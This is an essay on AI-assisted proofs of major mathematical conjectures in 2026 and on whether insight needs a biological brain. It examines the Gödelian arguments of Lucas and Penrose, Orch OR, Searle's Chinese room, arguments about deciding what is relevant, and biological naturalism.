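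Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, says he wanted to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simpler case, and that he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the zeta function. He says Claude suggested the length of the chain and supplied technical knowledge he lacked. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", but adds that the result, unlike other recent AI proofs, seems to have needed his expertise. The mathematician Steven Strogatz called the pair "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse", according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

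An earlier attempt also suggests that guidance mattered. In August a member of Anthropic's staff asked a research version of Claude to attempt the hypothesis. Anthropic reported that it failed but raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. But the model may have improved by November, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of Alpöge's help.

In March, before the proof existed, Terence Tao explained why mathematicians prized the problem. Williams quotes him as "pretty sure" that a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. By that standard the proof contains an important insight, but a person and a machine reached it together over weeks of work. The proof is good evidence that a machine can contribute to a discovery this important, while the Unique Games proof is better evidence of what a machine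 can do with little help.

Wyeth's claim that LLMs had never done anything important is now false. Benson-Tilsen's doubt about new concepts is harder to settle, because both proofs use a great deal of human mathematics, as proofs by humans also do. Similarly, Quanta Magazine reports that the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers noted that the model behind the unit distance result had relied on highly non-trivial human work, but thought that no human should get credit for the solution.

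### Solving and understanding

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they objected that companies treat famous problems as a benchmark, when solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis two months later illustrated their concern. Alpöge released it as 175,187 files of code for the proof checker Lean, about 17 million lines, with no readable paper. Rubinstein records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that several independent programs confirmed every step. But the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł, quoted by Romero, complained that the purpose of mathematics is to ask why, and that this proof "doesn't answer it at all".

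Understanding of the proof has improved since then, but the hardest part remains obscure. Working with Claude, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic cut the code to about 76,000 lines within five days. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of AI models, but it reduces the main estimate to 13 hypotheses and proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a shorter derivation but omits the proof of the key arithmetic bound. People can now explain mainly how the bound implies the hypothesis. The proof of the bound, which contains most of the new mathematics, is still hard to follow outside Lean.

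This matters for insight because restructuring a problem normally also explains the answer. Anyone who solves the domino puzzle by counting colours also knows why no arrangement works. A computer that checked every arrangement would reach the same answer without that explanation. If the AI proofs were like this exhaustive check, they would solve problems without insight.

AI models appear to offer more than a bare verdict that a theorem is true. Claude proposed the length of the chain because each link would stand in for one repeated zero, a reason that concerns the structure of the whole argument. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI, but when she asked OpenAI's Astra what the noise test achieved, it assembled a sensible statement from claims scattered through the paper. Neither episode proves that a model understands as a mathematician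 does.

The medallists' distinction is also mainly about what people understand. A discoverer can have an insight long before anyone else grasps it. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians took about three years to work through it. But Perelman could explain his own proof, while Alpöge released one that he had not yet mastered. In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) defends Alpöge, arguing that a proof is now separate from its author's understanding of it. Persiflage compares the discovery to taking a book off a shelf in a library that contains every possible book, but later agreed with a reader that this makes it sound too passive. Almost every book in such a library is gibberish, so the difficulty is in finding the right one.

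In *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026), who was among the medallists, invites people to use AI to enhance human understanding of mathematics rather than substitute for it.

### The creative spark

Ben Goertzel's complaint that Astra lacks a creative spark appeared in Musser's article on 17 September, about three weeks before OpenAI released the Unique Games proof. He may well have been able to do everything Astra did for him, but nobody had proved the conjecture before OpenAI's internal model did. That model may also have been stronger than the one he was using.

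Creativity includes choosing questions as well as answering them, and his complaint has more force when applied to choosing them. Erdős, Khot and Riemann posed the problems, and people decided that they were worth the computing time. Quanta Magazine reported in April that AI systems had sometimes formulated conjectures of their own and then proved them, but none of the year's celebrated results answered a question that came from an AI system. Mathematicians usually need decades to discover which questions were fruitful, so it is too early to know whether machines are bad at choosing them.

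The reported successes also leave out failures. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi notes that when OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems in August, its researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems and failed. These failures show that machines cannot produce insights on demand. People can't either, and had failed for 167 years to resolve the Riemann hypothesis.

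### Is mathematics special?

Williams raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. This is plausible partly because software can check a proof, which helps a model both during training and while it works on a problem.

Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and a model has ten options at each step, only one of them correct. If the model could check only the finished proof, it might have to try 10^1,000 combinations, which is impossible in practice. Checking each step separately would make the search easy, because the model would need at most 10,000 tries.

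Real proofs are harder than this, because at every point there are countless valid steps and most of them lead nowhere. Lean can confirm that a step follows from the previous ones, but it can't check whether a strange recursive code will ever settle the Unique Games Conjecture. The model has to judge which ideas are promising, and this judgement is the part of the work that most resembles insight. So having a checker helps explain why AI advanced so quickly in mathematics, but it doesn't account for the ideas themselves.

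Mistakes are more common where nobody has used a checker. The day after OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts in October, it withdrew three and corrected 14 because of sign errors, Huxiu reports. Many of the papers had no Lean version. In fields such as history, management or much of biology, no program can find the errors, and people may need years to learn whether an idea is good. AI may have fewer insights in those fields, or people may be slower to recognise them.

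Demis Hassabis has suggested a test that would help distinguish these explanations. Researchers would train a model only on text written before 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Albert Einstein did by 1915. The model could not have read the answer, and the judges would already know the idea was good. But the model would have much less text to learn from than current models do, so a failure would be hard to interpret.

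## Whether insight needs a biological brain

Even after the AI proofs of 2026, some philosophers and scientists believe that a living brain does something no computer can do. Some predict that machines will fail at certain tasks. Others accept that a machine might do everything a person does but deny that it would understand or feel anything. Test results can refute only the first group's prediction.

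### Gödel's theorem

The most precise of these arguments starts from a theorem about formal systems that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules so exact that a machine could check every proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed that for any formal system F that can handle basic arithmetic, one can write an arithmetical statement G that amounts to "F cannot prove this statement". If F proved G, it could also prove that it had proved G, which contradicts G. A consistent F therefore cannot prove G, which is what G states, so G is true.

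The Oxford philosopher John Lucas used the theorem to argue that minds are not machines. In outline, Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that some machine can do everything a human mind can do.
2. The machine has a limited number of rules and starting assumptions, so the arithmetical statements it produces are the theorems of some formal system F.
3. If F is consistent, the machine cannot produce F's Gödel statement G.
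4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
5. The person can do something that the machine cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

Adding G to the machine's axioms does not help, because the enlarged machine has a new Gödel statement. The same is true of a machine that keeps adding Gödel statements by rule.

The weak point is the claim that a person can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the person has to know that F is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent F can't prove its own consistency, so a person whose reasoning is captured by F may be in the same position as the machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, Hilary Putnam made this objection to Lucas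 in conversation before Lucas's paper appeared.

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that a formal system describing a human mind would probably be far too complicated for anyone to check. Even short lists of axioms have misled experts. Gottlob Frege thought that his axioms for arithmetic were plain laws of logic until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. An LLM's developers have its entire program, including every weight, but nobody could tell from the weights whether the model will ever contradict itself.

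C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself, while everyone else can see that it is true. This hardly shows that his mind is weaker than theirs.

Human mathematicians may not be consistent. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the mistake for 11 years. Lucas argued that such inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies", because people withdraw a claim when they notice a contradiction. That describes people reasonably well, but engineers can also build machines that withdraw claims. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) extends Gödel's result to machines of this kind, so revising one's beliefs does not fully avoid it. A critic of Lucas can accept that extension, because a person trying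 to outdo the machine would still need to know that its final beliefs were consistent.

Gödel himself was more cautious. In a 1951 lecture he said that either the human mind surpasses any finite machine or there are mathematical problems that nobody could ever solve, and his theorem does not settle which is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Lucas thought Gödel rejected the second possibility, but this rejection was a belief about mathematics rather than something Gödel had proved.

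Even if a version of Lucas's argument succeeded, it would have little bearing on whether AI can do human work. Lucas wanted to show that minds and machines are different, not that minds are superior. He allowed that a machine might do better than a human mind "in nearly all respects", and he admitted that the question on which it fails is trivial.

### Penrose's version

The physicist and mathematician Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The later book contains a version that does not require anyone to inspect a formal system and see that it is consistent. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, restates it roughly like this:

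1. Suppose I know that a formal system F captures my powers of reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F".
3. I therefore know that the Gödel statement of F′ is true.
4. F′ cannot prove its own Gödel statement.
5. But I am now reasoning with F plus the knowledge that I am F, so F′ captures everything I can establish. I both can and cannot establish the statement.
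6. F therefore does not capture my reasoning, and the same goes for any other formal system.

Chalmers found this much harder to answer than Lucas's argument, but he located the mistake in the assumption that I know my reasoning is sound. He showed that this assumption leads to a contradiction even if the reasoner is not a computer. Let B(A) mean "I believe A", and construct a statement G such that

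$$G \leftrightarrow \neg B(G)$$

In words, G is "I do not believe G". Suppose a reasoner is certain that its beliefs are consistent. It can work out that believing G would make its beliefs contradictory, since it would also notice that it believed G. It concludes that it doesn't believe G. But that conclusion is G itself, so it now believes G and has contradicted itself.

This reasoning does not mention machines, so Penrose can't blame the contradiction on the idea that the mind is a machine. Our reasoning may be sound, but we can't be completely certain that it is. Penrose replied to related criticism by distinguishing mathematicians' correctable mistakes from the truths they regard as "unassailable". This does not answer Chalmers's objection, which is already about what a reasoner regards as unassailable.

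*Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) reports that most philosophers and logicians find these Gödelian arguments less than fully convincing but disagree about what is wrong with them. In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995), the logician Solomon Feferman agrees with Penrose's conclusion, calling a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but finds that Penrose's reasoning adds nothing to the case against such a model. He was more impressed by how mathematicians work. A simple theorem-proving machine would generate proofs one after another until it reached the right one, whereas people use analogy, experience and inspiration. This described the contrast well in 1995, but an LLM does not search through all possible proofs either.

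*Provability of Consistency* (2026) raises a different objection to Lucas and Penrose, though the older objections work without it. It argues that the standard axioms of arithmetic can be used to verify that derivations from them contain no contradictions, even though they can't prove the single formula that Gödel used to express consistency. If this is the right way to understand consistency, formal systems do not have the limitation that Lucas relied on.

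Gödel's ideas do place some limits on AI. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) considers a system that never makes a false claim and that people are entitled to trust never to make one. For any such system, there are problems that it cannot solve but that people can solve and prove they have solved. The paper does not aim to show that people reason better than machines in general. The limit also does not apply to a system that occasionally makes mistakes, as LLMs and mathematicians do.

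### Quantum effects in the brain

If mathematical understanding is not computation, the brain must do something that computers can't. Penrose looked to physics for this process. Standard quantum mechanics is not enough, because an ordinary computer can calculate what a quantum system will do, though it may take an impractically long time. Penrose therefore needed a new physical process whose behavior no computer could calculate, even in principle.

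He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff located this process in microtubules, hollow tubes made of the protein tubulin that give cells their shape and carry material around inside them. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several possible states. Penrose proposed that a superposition ends by itself after a time that depends on gravity:

$$\tau \approx \frac{\hbar}{E_G}$$

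Here ħ is a constant of nature, about 10^-34 joule-seconds, and E_G measures how much the possible states differ in their gravitational effects. The larger the difference, the sooner the superposition ends. According to *What if consciousness is not an emergent property of the brain?*, each such event is supposed to be a moment of experience. Proteins attached to the microtubules coordinate the events, and neurons amplify them. The theory is called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR.

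Contact with surrounding particles destroys superpositions, a process called decoherence. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10^-13 seconds. Hameroff and Penrose had suggested conscious moments of about 25 milliseconds, which is 250 billion times longer. Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had assumed a much wider separation between the states than the theory requires. Their corrected estimate was 10 to 100 microseconds, and they suggested that the surroundings of a microtubule might protect the superposition for longer. Without that protection, even 100 microseconds is 250 times too short.

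Recent experiments give some support to the idea that microtubules are involved in consciousness. In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules, then an anaesthetic gas. The treated rats took about 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex of turning upright when placed on their backs. *Quantum theories of consciousness*, a critical review, reports that another group broadly replicated the effect with other drugs. But stabilising microtubules changes many ordinary processes in a cell, so the delay is not evidence of a quantum process specifically.

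Other researchers have looked at how energy from light moves through tubulin. Two anaesthetics reduced the distance it travelled from 6.6 nanometres to 5.6 and 5.8, according to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*. Even the longest of these distances is shorter than one unit of tubulin, which is about 8 nanometres long, whereas Orch OR needs coordinated quantum states across many neurons. If Orch OR is right, stronger anaesthetics should dampen quantum effects in microtubules more than weaker ones do. According to the review, only computer models have shown this pattern so far.

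The senior researcher on the rat study is more confident. In *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, Wiest (2025) argues that Orch OR specifically predicted the anaesthesia results. Yet in October 2026, *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* was still arguing for measuring quantum coherence in microtubules directly, which would be a much better test.

None of these experiments concerns mathematics. An anaesthetic that makes a rat unconscious would also stop a mathematician from proving theorems, but so would a lack of oxygen. Penrose would still need the argument from Gödel's theorem to connect the experiments with insight. Chalmers adds that it is no easier to see why a quantum process in a microtubule should produce experience than why a computation should.

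### The Chinese room

In a thought experiment published in 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a locked room with a book of rules in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he can't read. He follows the rules for manipulating the characters by their shapes, and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. He has done what a computer running a program does, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle did not predict that computers would fail at anything.

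Searle later put the argument more formally:

1. Programs work only on the form of symbols, or syntax.
2. Thoughts have meaning, or semantics.
3. Manipulating symbols by their form is not enough to produce meaning.
4. Running a program is therefore not enough to produce thoughts.

A popular response, the systems reply, is that the understanding could belong to the man, the rule book and the paper together. The man is only one part of that system, like a single nerve cell in a brain, which nobody expects to understand Chinese. Searle answered that if he memorised the book and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside him and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

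Defenders of the systems reply can say that his head would then contain two systems with different knowledge. He might say steak when asked in English for his favourite food, but write the Chinese characters for noodles when asked in Chinese, without knowing what he had written. The fact that he can't read his own answer is not evidence that nothing in his head understood the question.

The example also encourages people to imagine a modest rule book. Suppose instead that the man runs a language model by hand, and that the model uses a trillion weights for each token, with one multiplication and one addition per weight. At one operation a second, he would need about 63,000 years to produce a single token. Intuitions about whether a process on this scale could understand something are hard to trust. This weakens the thought experiment as support for Searle's claim that syntax can't produce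 meaning, though it doesn't refute the claim.

According to the robot reply, a program could acquire meaning if it controlled a robot with cameras and limbs, because its symbols would be connected to the things they stand for. Searle replied that the cameras' signals would reach the man in the room as more symbols. But this objection, like Feser's similar argument, would also apply to brains, since they receive only physical signals. Fenoglio also doubts that a body would be enough, but because he thinks meaning depends on people holding one another to account.

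Searle thought that brains have causal powers that produce understanding, as other organs produce milk or bile. He thought another machine might have these powers too, but that running the right program would not be enough to give it them, any more than simulating a storm on a computer makes anyone wet.

But simulation sometimes produces the real thing. A simulated pocket calculator really adds, and two people who play on a simulated chessboard really play chess. Thought is like a storm if it depends on a particular kind of physical process, and like addition if it depends on how the system handles information. Searle never specified the brain's causal powers precisely enough to test whether a machine has them, so his comparison with storms assumes what he was trying to show.

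### Deciding what is relevant

Other critics give a reason to expect failures in behaviour. In a story from 1984, the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot, designed to deduce all the consequences of its actions. The bomb explodes just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot sorts the consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones, and is still listing thousands of things to ignore when its time runs out.

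In 2024 the biologist Johannes Jaeger, the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and colleagues argued that computers can't solve this problem in general. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An algorithm can only solve a problem that somebody has already defined, with a fixed set of possible states and actions.
2. The real world does not come divided up in this way, so an agent first has to pick out what is relevant.
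3. A rule for picking out what is relevant would itself need a definition of the situation, and so would any rule for choosing that definition.
4. Living things avoid this regress because they have to keep themselves alive, which makes some things matter to them.
5. A computer does not maintain itself in this way, so nothing is relevant to it except what people have defined as relevant.

Dennett's robots illustrate the difficulty well, but modern networks work differently. An LLM calculates how much each earlier token should influence the next step. The method of calculation is fixed, but the results depend on the text and the model's learned weights. No programmer has to list the relevant facts, and the model doesn't have to check and reject each irrelevant one. A brain may do something similar, since physical laws fix how its cells behave without specifying what the person will find relevant.

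Jaeger and colleagues could reply that an LLM gets its sense of relevance secondhand, from the people who wrote its training text and chose its rewards. This is largely true, but people also get much of theirs from evolution and upbringing, and an LLM's performance depends on whether its sense of relevance works in new situations. Self-maintenance explains why food matters to a bacterium, but it is less obvious how it explains why a recursive code matters to someone trying to prove a theorem.

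In a related paper from 2022, Andrea Roli, Jaeger and the biologist Stuart Kauffman argued that nobody can list all the possible uses of an object or deduce one use from another, because new uses depend on new goals and surroundings. A screwdriver, for example, can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, hold a door open or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. They argue that an algorithm can't find uses outside the set of possibilities fixed at its start. Organisms find such uses all the time, and a machine with general intelligence would have to as well.

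The problem with this argument is that a fixed set of possibilities need not be a list someone has written down. A keyboard has a fixed set of keys, but people can use it to describe inventions nobody had thought of before. Likewise, an LLM can produce any text its tokens can spell out, including a description of a new use for a screwdriver. The hard part is finding the good ideas among all the possible texts, and only tests can show how well a system does this. The argument is more plausible for physical skills, because a robot may have to handle a tool to discover what the tool can do.

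### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues presented a mathematical proof that nobody can build human-like AI by machine learning in a practical amount of time. Their argument is about whether a learning method could find the right program. It does not depend on biology, because they accept that thinking may be a kind of computation.

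Their imaginary engineer can draw examples of situations and human responses from some distribution D. She wants a program A, no longer than a given length, that satisfies

$$\Pr_{s \sim D}[A(s) \in B_s] \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon$$

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that would be human-like in situation s. The fraction is the chance that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like, so the program only has to beat chance by a small margin ε. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that a practical method for finding such a program would also solve NP-hard problems, for which most computer scientists think no practical method exists.

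Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, objected later that year that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof allows the examples to follow almost any pattern, but its conclusion is about human behaviour, whose patterns might be much easier to learn.

Suppose a learner sees messages paired with versions encrypted using a secret key. If the encryption is good, no practical method can learn from these examples how to encrypt new messages, so no practical method can learn every pattern. A machine may still be able to learn English, because English contains many regularities that it can pick up one at a time. According to Guerzhoy, someone repairing the proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the kinds of pattern that a particular learning system can learn easily. Nobody has done this, so the theorem does not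 support a conclusion about real AI.

Human intelligence is a reason to doubt van Rooij and colleagues' argument, because evolution and childhood produced human intelligence in a limited time. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that evolution had no target, whereas an engineer is trying to match an existing mind. That distinction is fair, but AGI doesn't require a machine to respond as a person would in every situation, just as a program can play chess better than any human without making human-like moves.

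Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith go even further in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), arguing that no computer can have human-level intelligence. They say human intelligence is a product of the brain and body, which form a complex system whose parts and patterns of interaction keep changing. They also say that mathematics can't model such a system accurately enough to predict what it will do, and that computers can run only mathematical models.

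Predicting a system is different from building another system with the same abilities. Meteorologists can't predict the weather in London on a particular day next year, but their models can produce a realistic year of London weather. Nobody can predict exactly what a child will say tomorrow, and a second child can be just as intelligent without saying the same things. Landgrebe and Smith must also assume that a machine needs a model of the brain. An engineer building a functional replica does not accept that assumption, and LLMs were never models of a brain.

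### Simulating the physics

The main argument on the other side is that a computer could in principle simulate everything a brain does:

1. A brain is a physical system that obeys the laws of physics.
2. A computer can calculate what those laws imply for a system like the brain, as accurately as necessary.
3. A computer could therefore work out which signals a brain would send to its muscles in any situation.
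4. Connected to a suitable body, it could do whatever that brain can do.

Penrose denies that a computer can calculate the relevant physics, but he relies on a process that nobody has observed. Computers seem able to approximate all the laws that physicists have confirmed at the temperatures and energies found in a brain. Small errors would make a simulation diverge from the original brain. This would matter for predicting what a particular person will say, but not for intelligence, because random variation in real nerve cells also changes what people do without making them stupid.

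An exact quantum simulation of a brain would need far too much memory. An exact quantum description of n particles with two states each takes 2^n numbers. For 300 particles this is about 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a brain contains more than 10^26 atoms. Any real simulation would have to leave out most of the detail. Whole brain emulation does this by representing cells and connections instead of atoms, but researchers don't know how much detail they can omit.

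So the argument supports the possibility of machine intelligence, but it doesn't show that anyone can build it or that a machine can become intelligent by learning language. A simulated brain would have all the brain's functions, including vision, movement and memory, so evidence that a few functions are enough has to come from systems that have only those functions.

A simulation might also match a person's behaviour without being conscious. Chalmers distinguishes what it takes to simulate the brain's physical action, what it takes to produce awareness, and what it takes to explain awareness. Someone can therefore hold, without contradiction, that computation is enough to simulate a brain but not to make the simulation aware.

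### Life and consciousness

The neuroscientist Anil Seth holds a view of this kind, which he calls biological naturalism, Searle's earlier term for his own position. Seth argues that consciousness is probably tied to being alive. On his account, the brain's most basic job is to predict and regulate the state of the body, and feelings such as hunger and fear come from this work. He also doubts that one can separate a brain's program from its material as one can with a computer, because a neuron's signalling depends on the same chemistry that keeps the cell alive.

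Seth does not infer from this that machines can't be intelligent. He thinks people confuse intelligence with consciousness because the two go together in humans. In *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* (2026), Seth, Block and Tononi accept that LLMs can imitate thought and feeling very well, but argue that neuroscientific evidence suggests intelligence alone is not enough for experience. If they are right, a machine could outperform people at every mental task without experiencing anything.

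Tim Crane also connects minds with organisms. In the interview with Arnold, he agrees that having a mind requires a single point of view on the world. An LLM may be answering hundreds of thousands of people at once, and if one person produced all those answers, we would suspect a breakdown. One could reply that each conversation resembles a separate copy of the model, with its own record of what has been said. Crane would presumably answer that a conversation isn't an organism. This dispute is about what counts as a mind, not about performance.

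### Predictions and results

The table compares what each argument implies about performance with the evidence from AI systems up to December 2026.

| Argument | Predicted failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas | A consistent machine cannot establish its own Gödel statement | No practical test; LLMs make inconsistent claims |
| Penrose | Machines lack the understanding behind original mathematics | AI proofs of major conjectures count strongly against this |
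| Searle | None | Performance is not in dispute |
| Jaeger, Vervaeke and colleagues | Machines fail when nobody has defined the problem | Mixed |
| Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman | Machines cannot find new uses and possibilities | Against it in mathematics; little evidence for physical objects |
| Van Rooij and colleagues | Learned systems will not respond like people across all situations | Models still make unhuman errors, but the theorem does not explain them |
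| Landgrebe and Smith | Machines will not master human conversation | GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute Turing test in 2025; longer relationships are a harder test |
| Seth | None for intelligence as such | Performance is not in dispute |

Penrose's prediction has held up worst. The London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *Roger Penrose's singular mind* describes his examples of chess positions in which people outperform computers. A chess program examines enormous numbers of moves, while a person notices that neither side can make progress and concludes that the game is a draw. This is the same kind of insight as counting colours in the domino puzzle. The article uses these examples to question whether machines will produce surprising original ideas. The examples show a weakness of programs that only search through moves, but the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture depended on a new code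 that surprised a specialist.

Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, points out that AI now outperforms most people at most intellectual tasks that are well defined enough to judge. Developers achieved this without exotic physics or any special mechanism for self-reference. Models can discuss Gödel's theorem and themselves because they learned to discuss almost everything. Aaronson still regards consciousness as a mystery and allows that Penrose could be right about it. FQxI's *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?* presents a 2024 conversation in which Penrose explains why he still thinks consciousness goes beyond computable physics.

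The prediction about undefined problems is harder to dismiss. AI systems have done poorly at work with changing goals and no clear measure of success, such as running a shop or designing useful evaluations. GPT-6 Astra did work out the aims of unfamiliar games without instructions, but those games had a goal to find, while a shopkeeper often has to decide what the goal should be.

Poor results at shopkeeping could also have more ordinary causes, such as unreliable memory or a lack of practice with feedback. If better memory and training steadily improve AI systems at such work, the argument that only living things can decide what is relevant will lose most of its remaining support. If the systems keep failing in the same way while they improve at everything else, Jaeger and colleagues will have a much stronger case.
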